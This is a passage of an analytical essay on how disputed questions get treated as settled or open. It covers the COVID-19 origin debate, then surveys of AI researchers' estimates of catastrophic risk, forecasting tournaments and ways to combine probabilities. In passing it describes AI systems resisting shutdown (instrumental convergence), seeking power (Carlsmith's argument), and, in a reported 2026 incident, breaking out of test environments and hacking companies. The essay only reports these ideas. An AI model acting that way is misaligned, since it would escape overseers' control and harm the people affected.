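Andersen and his colleagues did say that more data could change the balance of evidence. Private messages that congressional investigators released in 2023 show that some of them took the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously while working on the question. They say they changed their minds because of new evidence, as scientists should. Even so, the evidence in March 2020 supported their conclusion that the virus was not engineered, but not their claim that no laboratory scenario was plausible.

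*The Lancet*'s statement also failed to disclose a competing interest. Its organiser, Peter Daszak, ran an organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan institute, but the signatories declared no competing interests. The journal published a fuller disclosure in June 2021. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions would not have covered this case, because they apply only to dissenters, and here some of the people defending the accepted answer had the interest. Virologists could lose money and reputation if scientists wrongly blamed a laboratory, whereas the public would bear the risk of another accident if scientists wrongly cleared it.

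The claim that the question was settled soon affected what people could say. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that called the virus man-made. It stopped in May, when 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accident and a natural spillover were both still viable explanations.

Much of the evidence published since then favours the market. Studies in 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around it, including cases in people with no known link to it. In 2024, researchers reported genetic material from raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals in the stalls where investigators had found traces of the virus. This shows that the animals were there, but not that they were infected. In a survey published the same year, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%, though only about 15% of those invited had replied.

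Official bodies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. The FBI also favoured a laboratory origin, while several other American agencies had favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, also with low confidence. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested spread from animals. It could not exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied viral sequences from many early patients, details of the animals on sale, or information about the laboratories' work and safety.

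On those assessments, the question is still open in 2026, although the published evidence favours one answer. In April 2025 the White House launched a web page calling a laboratory leak the true origin of COVID-19, which repeated the 2020 mistake of treating the question as settled, but with the opposite answer.

### What the two mistakes cost

Treating a settled question as open mainly causes delay. The US Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans in the previous fifty years. Nobody knows how many smokers would have quit sooner without the tobacco industry's campaign, but if it accounted for even 1% of those deaths, it caused more than 200,000.

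When people treat an open question as settled, they may stop looking for the answer. If the pandemic did begin in a laboratory, scientists who dismissed the possibility made it easier for other laboratories to keep the same precautions. The Chinese government might have withheld its records whatever foreign scientists said, so it is hard to know how much evidence was lost because of the early statements. The statements probably also made some people trust experts less. Someone who learns that experts overstated their case about the virus may wonder whether they also overstated it about the vaccine, for which the evidence was far better.

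Suppose an editor calls a question settled once a certain share of experts agree. Of the next 100 disputes she covers, 70 concern settled questions and 30 concern open ones. If she sets the bar at 80%, she might present 5 settled questions as open and 10 open questions as settled. If she raises it to 97%, she might present only 1 open question as settled, but 30 settled questions as open. As long as she judges only by the share of experts who agree, she can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. A high bar also lets a company reopen a question by finding a few dissenters, while a low bar lets a field close a question by ignoring a few.

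How much evidence an editor needs before acting depends partly on what she plans to do. Biddle and Leuschner cite the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued that people should demand more evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug would be worse. Warning readers about cigarettes in 1954 would have done them little harm if the warning had been wrong, so an editor didn't need to wait for every expert to agree. Calling scientists conspiracy theorists, or deleting what they write, does more harm if they turn out to be right.

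She can make fewer mistakes of both kinds by looking at the evidence as well as the count, and by reporting on each claim separately. In March 2020, for example, she could have told readers that the virus showed no sign of deliberate design, and that outsiders did not yet know whether a laboratory in Wuhan had been handling it.

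## What surveys of AI experts show about catastrophic risk

In surveys by researchers and journalists, experts' median estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from below 1% to 25%. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on a very large scale, and *existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The definitions and the people asked vary between surveys, so two surveys can report very different figures without either being wrong.

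The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it surveyed people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2,778 responses.

Four other surveys covered different groups. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a larger survey led by University College London (UCL). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with the University of Queensland on a study of 272 specialists. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety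 and related fields, polled the people due to attend.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* give the results of an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that over half the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI development, which matches Cybernews's figures. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers that 50 Nordic researchers and experts gave the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

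| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI research | 15% | Probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5% |
| Field | By January 2025 | 111 people in machine learning, mostly academics | 10% | Agreement that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
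| UCL (Karanam) | 2025 or earlier | Over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries | 4% | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| MIT FutureTech | Late 2025 | 272 specialists from 37 countries | — | Probability, for each of 24 risks, of over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 risks on current trends |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | — | Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
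| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | — | Probability of a catastrophe caused by AI this century | Over 40% gave at least 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet | Reported November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | — | Risk that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050 | From low to 60–80%, and some gave no estimate |

The 2023 answers are old. The researchers who gave them expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but three years later two AI companies released proofs of the algebraic analogue of P versus NP. Field's respondents also answered before most of the AI systems now in use existed. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, but those answers are also two years old. The 2023 figures are still the usual point of comparison,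 and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) uses them.

Researchers' opinions about the pace of AI can change quickly, but their median estimate of the risk has been stable. AI Impacts asks when there will be *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the summer of 2022, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060, and fourteen months later the date had moved to 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, though the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The result for 2026 from a small survey by the news site Cybernews is close to the 2023 figures. This is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that researchers have become much more or less worried.

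### Four versions of one question

AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways to find out how much the wording mattered. It asked nearly everyone the last question in the table below and assigned each person one of the other three at random.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
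| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second row gives a reason to doubt that these answers are careful estimates. Losing control of an AI system is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second outcome can't be more probable than the first, yet its median was twice as high. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the median was probably higher because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

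People often quote the higher figure. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could be disastrous, told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts sees about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". He didn't say which year's survey he meant. In the 2023 survey, only one version of the question had a median of 10%, and it covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

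The same researchers were also hopeful. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. 55% attributed other people's concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, yet 70% wanted society to give research on AI safety a higher priority.

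### Probabilities and worries

Karanam's article answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". The UCL survey doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity may still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

In an AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of them. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the number of people who chose "extreme". Grace and colleagues point out that people could have been rating how bad each development would be, how likely it was, or both.

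The 3.4% also depends on how Karanam and the rest of the UCL team labelled the 3,718 answers they read by topic. They labelled 4.0% as being about alignment and control (making AI systems do what people want), 2.0% about advanced AI, and 1.0% about disempowerment. Some of the people who gave these answers may have had a catastrophe in mind. Together with the 3.4%, these labels cover at most 10.4% of answers, and fewer if some answers had more than one of them. Malicious use was the most common topic, at 10.6%, but that label doesn't separate petty fraud from engineered viruses.

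The UCL survey shows that extinction isn't the risk most AI researchers think of first, though newspapers often give the impression that it is. This finding isn't evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Karanam says the team valued the answers as a record of how researchers see the risks, rather than as predictions.

### Assumptions and definitions

Some surveys ask people to estimate the risk on the assumption that a particular event has already happened. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will build high-level machine intelligence this century, and a 10% chance that it would then destroy humanity. If she thinks less capable AI could not do so, her overall estimate of the risk from AI is 5%. She could honestly answer 10% to a survey that asks her to assume high-level machine intelligence is built, and 5% to one that does not.

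Reports on surveys can omit the assumptions in the questions. According to Playtech, Cybernews asked how plausible it was that a system capable of improving itself would be a major risk to humanity in the next five years, and 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Alliancy opens by saying that nearly two-thirds of the researchers consider a major risk within five years plausible, and mentions self-improvement only later. Only 26.2% thought such systems already existed, and another 21.4% expected them within two years. Some of the other respondents may have meant only that self-improving AI would be dangerous if it arrived.

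The specialists' estimates in the MIT FutureTech study also depended on what they assumed about precautions. They put 18 of the 24 risks above 10% if current trends continued without further intervention, but only five if reasonable, cost-effective precautions were taken. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on the study, lists the five as dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

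These risks should not be added up, because the categories overlap. A single cyberattack by a highly capable AI system, for example, could count under several of them. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but overlapping risks are not independent. The researchers also warn against combining the figures.

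Their definition of a catastrophe is also much less demanding than AI Impacts'. Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion in damage in 2005, so an event could meet the financial threshold without threatening most people's lives. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, called the results "incredibly worrisome" and said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would not tolerate such risks. He may be right, but a specialist could give all of these answers and still think extinction practically impossible.

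People can read the same definition and understand it differently. At the Summit on Existential Security, one respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. Not all respondents were thinking of machines acting against people's wishes, either. When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the danger of people using AI to seize power.

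In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% of the 327 who answered agreed that AI decisions could *plausibly* cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The question didn't cover how likely they thought such a catastrophe was or how much it worried them. One respondent might call a one-in-a-thousand chance plausible, while another might use the word only for chances above one in ten.

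Some of Svenska Dagbladet's respondents declined to give a figure because they thought too little was known. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60–80%, while others called it low and the evidence very weak. A survey that reports only a median leaves out people who think any number would be a guess, although their view bears directly on whether the question is open.

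### Who answers and who doesn't

AI Impacts found working e-mail addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 15% of them responded. If 47% of respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, they made up only 7% of the people invited. All or none of the 85% who didn't respond might have agreed with them, so the share of invited researchers who hold this view could in principle be anywhere from 7% to 92%.

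It is very unlikely to be near either end. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each and described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, so people could not easily choose to take part because of their views on extinction. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it. The team also looked up 589 people who hadn't responded and compared them with people who had. Researchers in industry, women and frequently cited authors were less likely to respond, but these differences don't seem large enough to change the results much.

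Katja Grace, who leads the survey, also reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. People campaigning about extinction therefore can't have produced the 5% by answering in large numbers. According to AI Impacts, the UCL survey had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of completed answers. AI Impacts has an interest in the comparison, but a response rate of 4% leaves more room for bias than its own survey's 15%.

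In Grace's check, some of the people who gave that 5% could not remember ever having thought about the subject, so they were hardly reporting a considered estimate. Many may have chosen a small round number to mean that extinction is unlikely but can't be ruled out. In another study, which Grace and colleagues describe, American college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that were nearly a million times lower if they had first seen examples of very improbable events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may protect them from an effect this large, but grant that researchers may still be affected to some extent.

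Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. One critic of the survey, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the questions came from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. He also objected that for some questions respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He would have preferred careful analysis of particular risks and how to reduce them.

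The point about the assumption is correct, but it doesn't explain the result, because the first extinction question makes no such assumption and its median was also 5%. Half of the respondents also saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Dietterich's wish for careful analysis is harder to answer. AI Impacts says that its figures are rough estimates that should lead to more dedicated analysis, and that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway. The survey best supports AI Impacts' further claim that even unreliable guesses can show that many people who work in AI take the danger seriously, which some commentators had denied.

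The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised how people used the previous survey. By early 2023, campaigners were saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they couldn't control AI. Mitchell pointed out that the claim rested on one question that only 162 people had answered. AI Impacts replies that it randomly chooses who sees each question, so a smaller group can still represent all participants. With 162 people, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and when 661 people answered the same question in 2023, 51% gave at least 10%. But Mitchell was right to be suspicious of the claim, because it relied on the question wording that produced the highest figure in 2023.

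Self-selection is a bigger problem in smaller surveys. Most of the ten safety researchers in Field's sample came through a fellowship that he also took part in. The summit's organisers invited people because they already worked on existential risk. One critic complained that attendees shared an outlook, received memos by prominent people with that outlook, and then answered a poll that the organisers presented as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The median of 25% still reflects the views of a particular community, and the organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people already concerned.

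### Who counts as an expert

The median depends heavily on which experts are asked. The first four rows of the table come from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions, answered the same question as specialists.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
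| Experts on nuclear and biological risk | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts on AI | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 experts on existential risk in general | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 1,321 authors of AI research | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

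The highest median is about 66 times the lowest, partly because the last two rows count disempowerment as well as extinction. But within the 2022 tournament, where the question was the same, the existential risk experts' median was more than twelve times the superforecasters' median. The specialist groups are harder to distinguish from one another, because the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49% to 10%, which includes the medians of both other groups of specialists.

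The people who build AI systems are worth asking about catastrophic risk because they know how the systems work and where they fail. But a catastrophe also depends on what governments, companies and criminals do with the technology, and people don't learn about that by designing neural networks. Builders may also have an interest in playing down the danger, since doing so protects their work from regulation. Some sceptics cited by TVW see the opposite problem, that talk of doomsday could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. Builders also disagree with each other. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the greater danger.

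Safety researchers have studied catastrophic risk from AI the most, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. Philosophy of religion has the same problem. In a 2009 survey, about 15% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 70% of philosophers of religion. The survey can't show whether the specialists understand the arguments better or whether believers are more likely to become specialists.

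Field's results are ambiguous in the same way. He asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. On whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71 respectively. Respondents tended to fall into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people might not be able to control.

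The least concerned people in Field's survey were also the least familiar with safety research. Across the whole survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off, or had heard only the name. Field thinks unfamiliarity with ideas like this significantly influences how people judge the risk. That may be true, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about safety. Knowing the vocabulary is also an imperfect test, since a researcher may have thought hard about whether machines would resist being switched off without having met the term.

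Field's respondents were less divided than the two clusters suggest. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. They may think that the danger is real but often exaggerated.

Specialists in other fields know about different parts of the problem. Whether AI could help someone start a pandemic depends partly on how hard it is to grow and spread a virus, which a biologist can judge better than a programmer. An intelligence officer may know more about who would try it, and an economist about how quickly companies will hand decisions over to machines. None of them is an expert on the whole question, so each would have to rely on the others for the rest.

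Security specialists seem to be worried, at least in one survey. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that respondents were very confident AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and that a sizeable minority feared very harmful consequences. The same institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* says that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. That support is a reason to read the questions carefully, though it doesn't make the answers false. For example, "outside human control" could describe a harmless program that nobody supervises.

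Asking AI systems does not solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including quotations from earlier surveys, so the 241 answers contain far less information than 241 independent answers would.

Superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI, but they have shown they can judge probabilities on other subjects. Goldman would count their track records in their favour, though these come from questions about the next few years, not the next century. People can therefore support the figure they want by citing forecasters for a low one or safety researchers for a high one, and both groups have a reasonable claim to be experts.

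### When the two sides talked

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, brought together 22 people for eight weeks to see whether the views of concerned and sceptical participants would move closer if they examined each other's reasons. Psychologists call this kind of project, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, an *adversarial collaboration*. The concerned participants were all specialists in AI or existential risk, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

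They read background material, discussed the arguments and tried to explain the other side's position. They also looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030, so that people wouldn't have to wait until 2100 to learn who was closer to the truth.

The discussions changed little, and at the end the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to such a question would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

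The institute published the results in March 2024 and considered several explanations for the disagreement. The participants seemed to understand each other's arguments, so the gap wasn't simply a misunderstanding. They had broadly similar expectations for what would happen by 2030, but disagreed more about what would come later and how to think about it. The sceptics generally expected slower change and wanted strong evidence before accepting that something unprecedented would happen. Many of the concerned participants thought that creating machines more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

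The groups were closer on a broader question, the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the harm might come and how extreme it would be.

This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how often experts in general would persuade each other. The participants also gave their answers before the incidents of 2026 that TVW mentions, in which AI models reportedly broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies, and some may have changed their minds since.

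The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters every month. In one early question, the panel predicted what share of its own members would say in 2030 that AI had developed most like a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as an ordinary probability and corrected it after a critic objected. A predicted share is different from a probability. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but they would all think there was no chance of a majority choosing it.

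The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, of when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Most of these people did not take part in the 2023 collaboration, and the question wasn't about extinction. But if superforecasters now expect such systems as early as experts do, any remaining disagreement between the two groups about extinction is probably less about when the systems will arrive than about what would happen afterwards.

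## When the disputed claim is a probability

The sentence "AI could cause a catastrophe" can mean that a catastrophe is possible, that its chance is above some level (such as 1%), or that its chance is a particular number (such as 5%). Evidence that settles one of these claims may leave the others open.

Geologists agree that a large earthquake could strike San Francisco in the next thirty years, because the faults are there and one of them wrecked the city in 1906. But seismologists who model the faults differently get different probabilities. If every defensible model gives a figure between 20% and 60%, it is settled that such an earthquake is possible and that its chance is above 10%. Whether its chance is above 40% is still open, and so is the exact number.

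Someone who says that a catastrophe is possible is claiming very little. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström points out that a risk is just a probability above zero that something will go wrong. He considers the objection that a superintelligent machine would work out the true morality and act on it, and replies that unless people can be certain of this, the objection lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The same reasoning would make an alien invasion a risk, so the claim that a catastrophe is possible is too weak to guide a government. Häggström is wary of the word "nonzero" because it makes people think of tiny probabilities, and his own estimate for the next hundred years is about 10%.

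Anyone who denies that a catastrophe is possible has to put its chance at exactly zero. AI researchers' answers to AI Impacts' question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. By the rules of probability, no evidence can raise a chance of zero, so a researcher who meant 0% literally could never learn that she was wrong. Most of those who answered 0% probably meant that the chance was too small to worry about, which is a claim about how likely a catastrophe is, not whether one is possible.

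### Combining five answers

Suppose a regulator has promised to restrict a technology if its chance of causing a catastrophe is above 10%. She asks five experts, who say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. All of them put the chance above 0.05%, but only two put it above 10%, so she looks for a way to combine their answers.

| Rule | Result | Above the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 5% | No |
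| Mean (the sum divided by five) | 15.2% | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.0% | No |

For the last rule, she converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25. She multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root, about 0.042, and converts it back into a probability.

Each rule suits a different view of how experts go wrong. If the regulator thinks one of the five has the right probability but doesn't know which, she should use the mean. If she thinks they are all estimating the same figure and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. The median is a sensible choice if she suspects the most extreme answers are careless.

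The rules also respond differently to extreme answers. If the most worried expert says 90% instead of 50%, the mean rises to 23.2% and the geometric mean to 6.1%. If the least worried expert says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean drops to 1.0%. The median stays at 5% in both cases.

A similar choice affects published estimates. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when people's estimates of conditional probabilities span several orders of magnitude. He calculates a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. He is right that a mean can hide how many people give low figures. But someone deciding whether to take precautions has good reason to care about a one-in-five chance that the risk is 50%, even if the other four experts are much less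 worried.

No rule for combining the experts' answers removes their disagreement, because they still believe what they believed before. To choose a rule, the regulator has to decide how the experts are likely to be wrong, and they disagree about that too. The expert who said 0.1% presumably thinks the one who said 50% has made a serious mistake, and would object to any rule that gave both answers equal weight.

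Close agreement on a number is not enough to settle the question. The middle 90% of the 241 language models' estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, but the models were trained on much of the same text.

### What makes such a number reasonable

If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, we can check that the chance of drawing a white one is 40% by drawing many times with replacement. We can't check the probability that AI will destroy humanity this century in the same way, because we can't rerun the century. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of people's arguments about AI risk, includes the view that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, so any probability of AI doom is invalid. If this view were right, it would rule out "one in a million" as well as 20%, and sceptics could no longer call the risk tiny.

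In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that probabilities for one-off events are useful and that people can test them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred different one-off events. If about twenty of them happen, she is *well calibrated*, and others have reason to trust her the next time she says 20%. Alexander adds that a probability does not measure how much someone knows. A person would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin she knows is fair and to a coin she knows is biased, if she has no idea which way.

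Alexander goes too far when he says that a person with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. She could just as well divide the future into extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, and give each a third. But as he says, nobody is that ignorant. People know, for example, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new kind of nutcracker.

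We have more reason to take a forecaster's number seriously if she is well calibrated on other questions, her numbers are consistent with one another, and she has reasons that other people can examine. The AI Impacts medians were inconsistent, because the median probability of extinction through loss of control was higher than the median for extinction through AI of any kind.

Joseph Carlsmith offers reasons of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divides the argument into steps and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. In figures that Rose Hadshar quotes in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, the steps up to a disaster costing more than a trillion dollars were:

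- It becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems capable of seeking power (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that would (40%).
- Some of these systems do seek power, with effects on this scale (65%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14%. After further steps, Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe, which he later raised to more than 10%.

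Nobody can check the 40% by counting past cases, but a critic can say which step she rejects and what figure she would use instead. Carlsmith acknowledges that the division into steps affects the answer. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so using many steps can make the total too low. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. But with too few steps, people can easily overlook how many things would have to go wrong.

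### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. But they object to governments relying on estimates of existential risk from AI, because they think forecasters have no good way to justify those estimates to a sceptic.

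The most familiar way to justify a probability is to count similar cases, which together are called a *reference class*. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For human extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

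Forecasters can also use a reliable theory to estimate a probability. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one should happen. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nothing similar exists for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and government.

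That leaves the forecaster's own record, and they argue that a record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of how well she judges very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would give 1% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance, which is ten thousand times too high. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster with confidence using one standard scoring method, and about a trillion using another.

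The example shows that a good overall score can hide bad judgement about rare events, but Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the point when they call such errors undetectable. If the second forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If 1% were correct, there would be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of none happening. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore reveal her error, though a critic could still doubt that skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI.

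Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. They say that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. This argument resembles Rawls's view of what citizens owe one another. The argument may be a good reason for governments to be cautious about restricting AI, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

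Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will disagree about how small a negligible risk is. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also values numbers because forecasters can update them as news arrives. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still publishing articles saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. One successful forecast about a war can't show how well the same people would judge a risk without precedent.

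Another of Hickman's examples supports her case in a way she may not have intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, to which the sceptic gives a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it already put the overall risk at one in a hundred thousand, ten times the sceptic's original figure. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had only said "negligible" and "somewhat more worrying".

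*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a practical reply based on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing is also a choice, so officials in such cases can't avoid acting on rough and contested probabilities.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the debate over restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions, which they say would probably increase existential risk. That is also a claim about the probability of catastrophe, and they promised to defend it in a later essay. Until someone does, the reader seems right that unreliable forecasts are no better a reason to reject restrictions than to impose them.

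Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify an estimate of 5% over one of 3%, and an official who treats a survey median as a measurement is making a mistake. But a government can make some decisions without knowing which estimate is correct.

### The tournament and its accuracy check

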